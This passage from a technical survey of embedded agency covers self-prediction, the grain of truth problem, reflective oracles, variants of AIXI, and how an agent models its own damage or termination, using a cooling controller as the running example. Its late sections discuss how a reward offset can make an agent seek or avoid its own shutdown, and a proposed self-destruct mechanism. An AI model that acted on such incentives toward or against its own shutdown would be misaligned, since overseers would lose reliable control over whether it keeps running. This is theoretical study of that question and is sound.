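The cooling controller could probably manage with even less. It could simulate its fan-setting routine over the next ten minutes and leave out the routine that runs the simulation. This model would be useful, though it would cover only part of the controller.

### Predicting one's next output

A program's behaviour can sometimes be predicted without simulating it. If the controller's rule is to run the fans fast above 27°C, anyone who knows the temperature can predict the next command. It is harder to say whether one method could predict every program.

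Let $P$ be a proposed method that takes the text of a program and its current input and outputs either "slow" or "fast". A programmer can then write a controller called Contrary, which does the following:

1. It obtains its own source code, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. It runs $P$ on that code and the current sensor reading.
3. It sets the fans to the opposite of what $P$ predicts.

Contrary runs the fans fast if $P$ predicts "slow" and slowly if $P$ predicts "fast". If $P$ never answers, Contrary never sets the fans, and $P$ has not predicted that either. So $P$ fails for at least one program, whatever method it uses. A table below shows why this is called a diagonal argument. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road while the builders look at the map and build the road to make the map wrong.

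Real controllers have deadlines, which changes the result. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers programs that must decide within $T$ steps, with silence counting as one of the two answers (here, "slow"). Prediction is then always possible, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes in discussing Lloyd's argument, because a predictor can run the program for $T$ steps and report its answer. But Lloyd proves that no general predictor can always finish within $T$ steps. If one could, Contrary could run it and reverse its answer before the deadline. A slower predictor avoids this contradiction because Contrary reaches its deadline before it gets the prediction, so the fans stay slow and the predictor correctly outputs "slow".

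Lloyd cites a result that time on the order of $T^2$ is enough to compute the reversed answers. For programs limited to 1,000 steps, that is on the order of a million steps. Engineers with a faster computer could therefore predict all the controller's commands before it issued them. The controller could predict itself quickly if its rule were simple, but the engineers replace its program every month, and no method that is always quick would work for every version they might install.

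### One theorem behind these arguments

In 1969 William Lawvere showed that many arguments of this kind have the same structure. Yanofsky restates Lawvere's theorem without the abstract language. In a small example, each of three programs receives the text of every program as input and outputs a fan speed.

| | Text of program 1 | Text of program 2 | Text of program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | slow | fast | fast |
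| Program 2 | slow | slow | fast |
| Program 3 | fast | slow | fast |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows what each program does with its own text: slow, slow, fast. Swapping slow and fast gives fast, fast, slow. No row matches this, because it differs from row 1 in the first column, row 2 in the second and row 3 in the third. Adding more programs does not help, since the swapped diagonal of the larger table will be missing too.

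In general, let $f(t, t')$ be the value that $t'$ assigns to $t$, and let $\alpha$ be a rule that changes every value into a different one. Define

$$g(t) = \alpha(f(t, t))$$

If $g$ matched the row of some $t_0$, then $f(t_0, t_0)$ would equal $g(t_0)$, which is $\alpha(f(t_0, t_0))$. So $\alpha$ would leave $f(t_0, t_0)$ unchanged, which is impossible because $\alpha$ is defined to change every value. For Contrary, $\alpha$ swaps slow and fast.

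Yanofsky uses this theorem and its contrapositive to derive results that look quite different, including Cantor's theorem that some infinite sets are larger than others, Turing's theorem that no program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The contrapositive states that if the table contains every $g$ of this kind, then every rule $\alpha$ has a fixed point, a value that it leaves unchanged. Kleene's theorem follows because any computable rule for altering programs is itself a program and so already has a row in the table. The rule must therefore leave the behaviour of some program unchanged. An abstract version of von Neumann's machine also follows from the contrapositive.

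Fixed points thus explain the difference between holding one's code and predicting one's output. Every computable rule for altering programs has a fixed point, but the rule that swaps slow and fast does not. Yanofsky concludes that "there are really no paradoxes. There are limitations." He also shows that the altered entries don't have to be on the diagonal, as long as there is one in every row, and leaves open whether self-reference causes these limitations.

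### Measuring one's own exact state

A physical agent also has to find out what state it is in. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or randomly.

In the classical case, the reason is that the observer can vary in fewer ways than the whole system can, as *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains. Suppose the controller has three bits of memory and the rest of the room has two bits of detail. The memory has 8 possible states and the whole system has 32, so each memory state has to stand for four system states on average, and the controller cannot tell those four apart.

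An agent can also disturb what it measures. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, observes that an embedded observer has to interact with an object to inspect it, and that the interaction changes both. For example, a routine that checks the processor's temperature also warms the processor slightly.

The engineers could add a second computer to monitor the first. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* objects that a second observer has the same problem with its own state, so adding observers leads to another regress. The regress matters for a theory of perfect observation but much less in the clinic, where a monitor that reliably detected faults in the controller would be very useful even if nobody knew the monitor's own exact state.

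### Smaller, later and circular self-models

The most practical solution is to compress the self-model. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that living things do this because tracking every microscopic detail of themselves would take too many resources. The controller might record its processor's temperature in 16 bands, its recent memory errors in 4 bands, and which of 4 program versions it is running. That makes $16 \times 4 \times 4 = 256$ possible self-descriptions, so a single byte can store any one of them.

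However, the controller cannot detect any fault that leaves all three entries the same, as an error in its stored fan schedule might. The designer could add a checksum, a short number calculated from the program and its stored settings. A 32-bit checksum would miss a random change only about once in four billion cases. But it would not show what had changed, and a faulty processor might calculate it wrongly.

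The agent can instead describe an earlier state of itself. A saved copy of the controller's memory does not change while the controller examines it, as von Neumann required of his descriptions. Breuer's theorem concerns present states, so it does not rule out an exact record of the past. However, the record is out of date, and the processor may have started to fail since the controller made it. A complete record also needs more storage each time, because each copy includes the previous one. The regress becomes a sequence that grows for as long as the controller runs. If the controller uses 8 gigabytes of memory and saves a copy every hour, the latest copy takes up 192 gigabytes after a day.

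Some branches of mathematics allow circular objects directly. Domain theory, which the logician Dana Scott founded, constructs spaces in which each object can be both a function and an input to a function, so it makes sense to apply a program to itself. Abramsky and colleagues explain that this requires accepting functions that sometimes return no value. In Contrary's case, if "no answer" counts as a third value, and the opposite of no answer is no answer, then the equation $x = \text{opposite}(x)$ has a solution. This solution is mathematically consistent, but it corresponds to a predictor and a controller that both run forever, so the fans never get a command.

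Coalgebra describes objects by how they unfold rather than how they are built. In an example from Abramsky and colleagues, the equation $S = \langle a, b, S \rangle$ defines the endless sequence $a, b, a, b, \ldots$. A designer could similarly define a self-model as $M = \langle \text{room}, \text{code}, M \rangle$, which a computer can store in finite space by making the third entry a pointer back to the start. This resolves the regress of maps within maps, but only because every level is identical, and the pointer gives the controller no information about itself beyond what is in the first two entries. Coalgebra also cannot represent every kind of self-reference. It allows a set whose only member is itself, but not Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which has the same structure as Contrary.

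### Whether time removes the problem

Abramsky and colleagues argue that the paradoxes of self-reference arise from leaving out time. A system takes time to refer to itself, and by the end it is slightly different from the system that began. A diagram that includes time therefore shows a spiral instead of a loop. Their main example is the sentence "This sentence is false", which has no consistent truth value. If its value at each step depends on its value at the step before, the sentence alternates between true and false.

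Contrary is a good test of this idea. Suppose the fans start slow, Contrary sets them once a minute, and its predictor always forecasts that the next command will be the same as the last one.

| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | slow | fast | slow | fast |
| Command | fast | slow | fast | slow |

Abramsky and colleagues are right that there is no contradiction here, because each forecast leads to a later command and the fans never have to be both slow and fast. But every forecast is wrong. A predictor that always forecasts a change does no better, because Contrary then leaves the fans slow every minute while the predictor keeps forecasting "fast". Adding time explains how a system like Contrary can exist and what it will do, but it does not give Contrary an accurate forecast to read before it acts.

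An engineer who watched the fans could forecast the alternation perfectly, as long as Contrary did not read the forecast. The controller could likewise keep its forecasts away from the routine that sets the fans and use them only to warn the clinic of likely slowdowns. If a forecast must influence the choice, it can still be accurate when it is a probability. Given a forecast of even odds, Contrary could toss a coin, which would make the forecast correct. Reflective oracles extend this use of randomness to programs that reason about one another.

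## Forming beliefs about a world that contains the believer

A controller that cannot work out its next command in advance can still give each possible command a probability. It needs a way to revise these probabilities as evidence arrives, and most of the theory uses Bayes' rule. The rule works well if the truth is among the hypotheses the agent started with. For an agent inside its world, the truth includes the agent's own behaviour, which depends on what the agent believes.

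### Bayesian prediction and the grain of truth

A Bayesian predictor starts with a class of hypotheses and gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu)$. Its forecast is the weighted average of what the hypotheses predict:

$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the agent's latest action and $e$ is the next percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. When the percept arrives, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that percept, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

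A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the truth some positive weight, however small. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the forecasts of a predictor with such a prior converge to the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues also show that if the truth starts with weight $w(\mu)$, the predictor's expected total loss is at most $\log_2 (1/w(\mu))$ bits more than that of a predictor that knew the truth from the start. With a weight of 1/1,024, the expected extra loss is therefore at most 10 bits over the predictor's whole life.

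A Bayesian can do badly forever if its prior lacks a grain of truth. Suppose the load on the cooling controller's servers is high in half of all hours, but the controller considers only two hypotheses, that it is high in 30% of hours or that it is high in 70%. If 55 of the first 100 hours are high, an ordinary result, the odds favour the 70% hypothesis by $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1. If low hours later outnumber high hours by ten in total, the odds favour the 30% hypothesis by the same amount. The controller will keep switching between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and being nearly certain of the other.

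An engineer could fix this example by adding the missing hypothesis. That is much harder when the missing hypothesis describes the agent itself or another agent making predictions about it.

### Why adding the missing policy may not help

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this difficulty in 1993 for infinitely repeated games. They assumed that the players know the game and that each has a grain of truth about the others, meaning that it gives some probability to their true behaviour. They proved that play then converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing policy alone. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies for which this condition can hold. As Demski and Garrabrant note, the agents must meet the condition without knowing each other's behaviour precisely from the start.

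A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the clinic has two server rooms on one power circuit, each with its own controller. Both controllers get a point for every minute in which exactly one runs its fans fast, and each sees the other's past commands. The table shows what happens if a designer keeps adding the best policy to the class that each controller considers, with equal weight on each policy.

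| Policies considered | A best policy against them | Already in the class? |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow, always fast | A: start slow, then do the opposite of the other's first command forever | No |
| Always slow, always fast, A | B: start fast, then do the opposite of the other's first command forever | No |
| Always slow, always fast, A, B | Start at either speed. If the other's first command was the same, guess in minute 2, then do the opposite of the other's second command | No |

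Adding A raises the probability that the other controller starts slow to 2/3, so starting fast becomes better. Adding B removes that advantage and creates a new problem. If both controllers start slow, the other one is either "always slow" or A, and only its second command reveals which. The best policy now has to use information that none of the four policies in the class uses.

Meulemans and colleagues describe this circular dependency as the core of the grain of truth problem. A solution has to be a fixed point, a class that contains the best policies against itself. The class of all computable policies fails this test because the best policy against all of them is not computable. AIXI has the same problem with computable environments.

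Some small classes of policies contain the best policy to play against them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each policy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever weights an agent gives these policies, the best policy against them has the same form, so it belongs to the class. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property.

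A single self-modelling agent's beliefs also affect the world they describe. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent's prior helps to determine its policy, and its policy is part of the world it is trying to predict. Changing the prior therefore changes what is true of that world, whereas changing a weather forecaster's prior leaves the weather the same.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its own world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates the whole interleaved sequence of actions and percepts. It conditions the combined forecast on each action it could take next, and plans for the highest expected reward.

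As a result, joint AIXI's own actions change its beliefs. Suppose the controller gives equal weight to two programs for the whole room, one with a sound server and one with a faulty server. In the current conditions, the sound program would run the fans fast with probability 0.9, and the faulty one with probability 0.3. Once the history records a fast command, the weight of the sound program rises to

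$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

Standard AIXI would learn nothing about the server from its own command. Treating the command as evidence looks like a step towards representing dependencies, although whether an agent should choose an action for the sake of such evidence is a matter for its decision rule. The agent also benefits only if its hypotheses link it to its environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the prior treats the two as independent, joint AIXI makes the same forecasts as standard AIXI.

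They also prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the percept is always a copy of the action. Standard AIXI learns this easily because one of its hypotheses is the copying rule, which is never wrong. But for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the copy keeps falling short of 1 by at least a fixed margin. These probabilities multiply, so the probability of the whole record goes to zero in the limit. If the probability dropped to 0.9 a hundred times, for example, the probability of the whole record would be less than 1 in 37,000.

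Some of joint AIXI's programs stop or run forever without producing another symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter describe a repair, normalisation, which divides each of these probabilities by their total. If the copy has probability 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.001, the normalised probability of the copy is $0.6/0.601$, or about 0.998. With this change, the agent learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Joint AIXI therefore failed in the copying example because it gave too much weight to programs that produced the action and then nothing, not because it came to expect the wrong percept.

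Wyeth and Hutter think the repair is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, though the question is open. It may therefore not work for the cooling controller, since processor errors in a hot server are at least partly random.

The failure may also never occur in practice. The damaging sequence of actions is uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary chooses it. Wyeth and Hutter made this assumption because joint AIXI is uncomputable and so lies outside its own class of hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about its actions. But a deployed agent would choose its own actions, and might never choose the damaging sequence. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

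### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, and these do provide a class that contains its own best agents. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle $O$ takes a program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and answers whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$. The program $T$ may itself consult $O$. The rules for the answers are as follows:

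- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers 1.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1 - p$, the oracle answers 0.
- Otherwise, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random.

A good test is a version of Contrary, the program that sets the fans to the opposite of any prediction about it. Let 1 stand for fast and 0 for slow. Contrary obtains its own source code and queries the oracle about whether that code outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

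Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, so that Contrary outputs 1 with probability $1 - q$.

1. If $q = 1$, Contrary never outputs 1. The rules then require the answer 0, which contradicts $q = 1$.
2. If $q = 0$, Contrary always outputs 1. The rules then require the answer 1, which contradicts $q = 0$.
3. If $q$ lies between 0 and 1, the oracle is randomising, which the rules allow only if Contrary outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. So $1 - q = 1/2$, and $q = 1/2$.

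The oracle is consistent only if it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, though other questions require different probabilities. If Contrary asked about a threshold of 0.8 instead, the same reasoning would give $1 - q = 0.8$, so the oracle would answer 1 a fifth of the time.

This does not refute the diagonal argument, because the oracle is right only about the probability, and no program can predict how the coin will land before consulting the oracle.

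The rules also cover programs that never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5. For thresholds in between, either answer is allowed, so the oracle can in effect treat the unfinished runs as ones or zeros.

Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that reflective oracles exist but did not show how to find one. Leike and colleagues gave a procedure that lists all possible queries, assigns trial answers to the first $k$ of them, and checks these for consistency by running the programs for $k$ steps. It then moves on to $k + 1$, changing earlier answers if it cannot extend them consistently. The answers eventually settle on those of a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit-computable. The oracle cannot be used to determine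 which programs halt, because allowing it to randomise removes too much information.

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large class of environments. The class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate, including all computable ones. It also contains the Bayesian mixture over the class and an optimal policy for that mixture.

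The proof for the policy uses the oracle to compare two actions. Ordinary programs have trouble with this, because they can only approximate the values of the actions, and if the two values are equal, no approximation is precise enough to establish that. Let $V(\text{fast})$ and $V(\text{slow})$ be the values, both between 0 and 1. The agent queries the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

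$$\frac{V(\text{fast}) - V(\text{slow}) + 1}{2}$$

and runs the fans fast if the oracle answers that this is more than 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is 1. If they are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may randomise, but then it doesn't matter which action the agent takes.

Reflective AIXI is AIXI with this larger class of hypotheses. It can share a world with other agents like itself and still have a grain of truth. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, partly because a computer can approximate it with a procedure whose answers improve the longer it runs. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement.

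### When a grain of truth is not enough

Good predictions do not guarantee good behaviour. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Neither player knows that this is the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But each is almost certain that any change in its own play would bring zero reward forever, so neither ever deviates or learns that it is wrong.

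A belief is dogmatic if it stops the agent from taking the action that would disprove it. For example, a cooling controller could believe that running the fans slowly for even a minute will destroy the servers. It would then always run them fast and waste power forever, even though its forecasts about fast fans would be accurate and its prior could contain a full and correct description of the room.

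Leike and colleagues avoid the trap with Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, even one they do not know in advance. However, Meulemans and colleagues note that the random exploration can incapacitate the agent. They add that an incapacitated agent can still meet a guarantee of optimal behaviour in the long run, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything. This is a serious weakness in the guarantee for an agent that depends on its hardware.

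Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) revisited the 2016 result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They acknowledge that the earlier paper, which two of them co-wrote, focused on Thompson sampling and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem about Bayesian players. They supply that proof for known repeated games and also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

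### Self-AIXI

That agent answers a question raised by Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It keeps one Bayesian mixture over environments and another over policies, and uses the second to predict its later actions. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will afterwards act as predicted.

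This makes a difference when an agent is unreliable. Suppose that running the fans slowly for the next hour saves 2 units of reward as long as the controller speeds them up afterwards, but that the server overheats if it does not, for a net loss of 10. AIXI assumes that all its later choices will be the best ones, so it values slow fans at 2. If the controller has sped the fans up on time in only 70% of similar cases, Self-AIXI values them at

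$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 10 = -1.6$$

and runs the fans fast now. A self-model can therefore represent an agent's own mistakes. However, it predicts actions from the history alone. It could learn that mistakes follow high temperature readings, but not that they follow a fault that no sensor has detected.

Self-AIXI plans only one step beyond its self-model. As it gathers experience, the self-model learns to predict these one-step improvements. The next improvement then builds on them, so the agent in effect looks two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions, including that Self-AIXI has a grain of truth about its own policy. They did not show how to obtain this grain of truth, but Wyeth and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues have both since done so with reflective oracles.

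Another assumption is, roughly, that an arbitrary departure from the agent's usual behaviour does not greatly increase its expected shortfall from optimal play. Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable classes of hypotheses satisfy this condition, apart from some exotic exceptions, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. They constructed a simplicity prior, of the kind AIXI uses, under which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never reaches optimal behaviour, even though it has a grain of truth. Their counterexample uses a dogmatic belief like the ones in matching pennies.

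### Universes in place of environments

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else, so it does not treat its own actions as evidence about its environment. Embedded universal predictive intelligence, the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, removes this separation by using "universes" as hypotheses. The agent derives both a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e \mid h, a)$, from a weighted mixture $\rho$ of universes. It updates both models after every action and every percept.

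The theory treats mutual prediction in some detail. Suppose the same program may or may not be running in two server rooms. Each copy begins with probability 0.3 that the other controller is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that somebody chose the other controller's policy independently. The two controllers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over a shared power budget, and both defect in the first two rounds. An independently chosen policy would defect in the first round with probability 0.6, and in both rounds with probability 0.4. A copy was certain to match. The odds that the other is a copy therefore rise as follows:

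| Evidence | Odds of a copy |
|---|---|
| None | $0.3 / 0.7 \approx 0.43$ |
| Both defected once | $0.3 / (0.7 \times 0.6) \approx 0.71$ |
| Both defected twice | $0.3 / (0.7 \times 0.4) \approx 1.07$ |

In an example with this structure, Meulemans and colleagues show that the agents start cooperating and never stop once an opponent is more likely to be a copy than independent. If the initial probability of a copy is too low, they defect forever. The agents do not have to simulate each other or read each other's code.

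A simplicity prior makes copies fairly plausible from the start. If one controller takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing two unrelated controllers of that size in a universe takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of the same controller takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every prior of this type links some policies to some environments arbitrarily strongly, whichever programming language is used to measure description length.

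The agent still needs a grain of truth, now about the universe that contains it. Meulemans and colleagues provide this in two ways. The first extends the class that Leike and colleagues built with reflective oracles. The second replaces the reflective oracle with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture over programs that can all query the mixture itself about whether the next bit is 1 with probability greater than $p$. This definition is circular, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists.

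The new device handles programs that never finish more cleanly, since they add nothing to its forecasts. But it requires all agents to have the same prior, and it allows only a limited number of queries for each bit of output. The program has to set this limit before it makes the first query. This limit rules out planning over an unlimited future, so agents that use the device plan a finite number of steps and improve the approximation over time. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning.

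Most of the theory's results show that, under certain assumptions, agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that actually happens.

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of percepts and of the agent's own actions converge to the truth | A grain of truth about the actual universe |
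| In repeated games, agents that plan over an unlimited future approach a subjective embedded equilibrium | Also, positive probability for every possible history, full sight of past actions, and known rewards |
| In general environments, the same agents approach a version of this equilibrium that allows for private but correlated information | A grain of truth, and positive probability for every possible history |
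| Agents that plan a fixed number of steps approach an approximate version of the equilibrium | Also, the condition on departures from usual behaviour, which some simplicity priors violate, and two technical conditions on the mixture |
| Agents whose planning gets deeper and more accurate without limit do so too | A grain of truth, and positive probability for every possible history |

The equilibrium guarantees little outside repeated games. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, every set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. The beliefs only have to be right about what happens, and can be as pessimistic as necessary about what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. Embedded agents may be more vulnerable to this than AIXI, because they treat their own actions as evidence. For example, a controller could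 believe that slowing the fans would show that it lives in a universe where everything goes wrong.

The theorems show that an agent can predict a world that contains itself and others like it, but not that it will act well there.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) is, according to Wyeth and Hutter, among the more extreme departures from AIXI. Its hypotheses are about the physical world and which computations that world runs. The agent locates itself by working out where the world runs the agent's program, and on what inputs.

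The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory relaxes the need for a grain of truth. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. The controller could hypothesize that the load is high in between 30% and 70% of hours. If the true figure is 50%, this hypothesis is correct, though imprecise, and the controller does not have to swing between two false ones.

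The central construction is the bridge transform, which determines which computations a physical world runs. An agent with limited knowledge of mathematics does not know what every program outputs, so its hypotheses describe how the state of the world relates to the possible outputs. The world runs a program if the hypothesis rules out the program's output being different while the physical state stays the same. Otherwise, the world need not be running that program.

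For example, a program might output either "slow" or "fast", and a room might contain a log of fan speeds. Under one hypothesis, the log always matches the program's output. If the log shows "fast", the output could not have been "slow", so the room runs the program. Under another hypothesis, somebody has wired the fans to run fast whatever the program outputs. The output could then have been "slow" with the same log, so the log does not imply that the room runs the program. An agent that reasoned this way could in principle represent its own termination as a world that no longer runs its program.

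The best-known objection to the theory is that it restricts what the agent can prefer. The bridge transform can show that a world must run a computation, but it can never rule out that the world runs others too. Since the agent plans for the worst case, an agent that disliked a computation would have to assume the computation was running no matter what the agent did. Kosoy therefore requires that running more computations can never make things worse by the agent's standards. This monotonicity principle is hard to accept, because an agent that obeys it cannot count the existence of a suffering mind as worse than its absence. In 2025, Marcus Ogren proposed a version of the theory without this requirement.

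### What the idealisations cost

All these theories assume far more computation than any agent inside the world could perform. For example, at stage $k$, Leike and colleagues' procedure for finding a reflective oracle assigns each of the first $k$ queries one of $2^k + 1$ possible probabilities. At stage 10 there are $1{,}025^{10}$ possible sets of answers, or about $10^{30}$. The procedure can discard many of them without checking each one, but it has infinitely many stages. The bridge transform has a similar problem, because its full definition involves every rule for exchanging one combination of program outputs for another. Three programs with two possible outputs each have 8 combinations and $8^8$ such rules, or more than 16 million.

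Meulemans and colleagues accept that their agents are incomputable, and that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth. They consider large language models a partial analogue, since these also predict both their inputs and their own outputs. But these models learn from batches of past data instead of updating a prior over all possible universes, and no one yet knows how to make them predict a changing world as reliably as the theory requires.

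Agents that use a reflective oracle or a reflective universal inductor must also share the same one. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency", because the oracle fixes what the agents expect of each other before they meet. Two controllers from different manufacturers would not have a shared oracle or inductor.

The theories also leave the shared oracle out of the world, even though every agent's choices depend on its answers. The oracle never runs slowly, overheats or returns a corrupted answer. A real controller would have to run its approximation of the oracle on the same server it is trying to keep cool.

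## Modelling damage, corruption and termination

An overheating server can stop the cooling controller, or leave it running but change its commands. Either failure lowers the controller's later rewards, so a controller that ignores both when planning will overvalue actions that heat the server. AIXI's mathematics can already represent the chance of stopping, through a feature that arose for another reason, but changed commands are harder to represent.

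### Termination as missing probability

Like joint AIXI, AIXI has some hypotheses that stop producing percepts, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. No algorithm can find and remove all the hypotheses that stop producing percepts.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If no percept arrives, the policy has no new history to respond to, and the agent never acts again. After history $h$ and action $a$, the probability of death in the current cycle is

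$$L(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Suppose the controller is considering a plan that runs the servers hard for two cycles, and that each temperature reading is either normal or hot.

| | Normal | Hot | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cycle 2, if still running | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The controller survives both cycles with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If it receives a reward of 0.6 for each cycle it survives, the plan's expected total reward is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.72 \times 0.6 = 0.972$. A plan with the same reward per cycle and no risk yields 1.2, so the controller chooses the safe plan.

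Now suppose an engineer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that each cycle gives a reward of −0.4. The safe plan is then worth −0.8 and the risky plan is worth $-0.4 \times (0.9 + 0.72) = -0.648$, so the controller now prefers the risky plan, even though it may terminate the controller.

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because every plan loses the same amount. It can change them when a plan may end early, because that plan loses less. Martin and colleagues prove that missing probability affects an agent's choices exactly as a permanent state with zero reward would. Zero is the worst reward if all others are positive and the best if all others are negative, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death in the first case and seeks it in the second. A designer can prevent such accidents by adding an explicit state for termination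 and choosing its reward. Martin and colleagues also suggest using the effect deliberately, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but they accept that such an agent would also be a safety risk.

It is unclear whether the probability shortfall should count as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying, since a program that stops producing output may just be a poor hypothesis. They propose treating the shortfall as ignorance, so that the agent values each policy under the least favourable way of assigning the missing probability.

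If the lowest possible reward is zero, both readings give the same values. Otherwise they can differ, as in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous. One action pays 1 and is safe. The other pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the agent collects. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the gap means death, always taking the risk is worth

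$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \times \frac{1}{2^t} \times \frac{1}{2^t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If the gap represents ignorance, the worst the agent can assume is a reward of 1 in every missing cycle, which raises the risky policy's value to 4/3. The agent then makes the opposite choice, even though the numbers in the example are the same. An engineer who wants the controller to avoid shutdown should probably not rely on how a semimeasure is interpreted.

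### When the chosen action is not the one that happens

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) introduces the Heating Up game to show what AIXI's framework leaves out. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten for a reward of 10. Cracking the box takes a very long computation. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent's hardware gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0.

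Soares argues that no environment in Hutter's framework can express this game. The environment receives the agent's action but not the heat from computing it. Two programs that chose the same action would have to receive the same reward, even if one used a short calculation and the other a long one that produced more heat.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that this is not a very good example. If a practical approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it can learn from experience that some of them produce heat. If it does not control them, the game is unfair, although the agent could still learn to predict that it will heat up. Wyeth suggests changing the game so that heat makes the hardware take actions the agent did not intend. This is action corruption, in which the environment changes the action an agent selects before it occurs.

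He also gives a simpler example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up the site of a nuclear disaster, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. If the robot ran AIXI, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. AIXI predicts its percepts but only plans its actions, so however often the robot misbehaved there, it would not learn to expect that it would do so again.

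Suppose the robot has tried to leave such a room ten times, and radiation changed "leave" to "stay" on four of them. AIXI's history contains the actions that occurred, six "leave" and four "stay", each with its usual effect. AIXI concludes that "leave" always works, and it assumes it will choose "leave" next time. It is therefore certain it will get out, when its real chance is about 60%.

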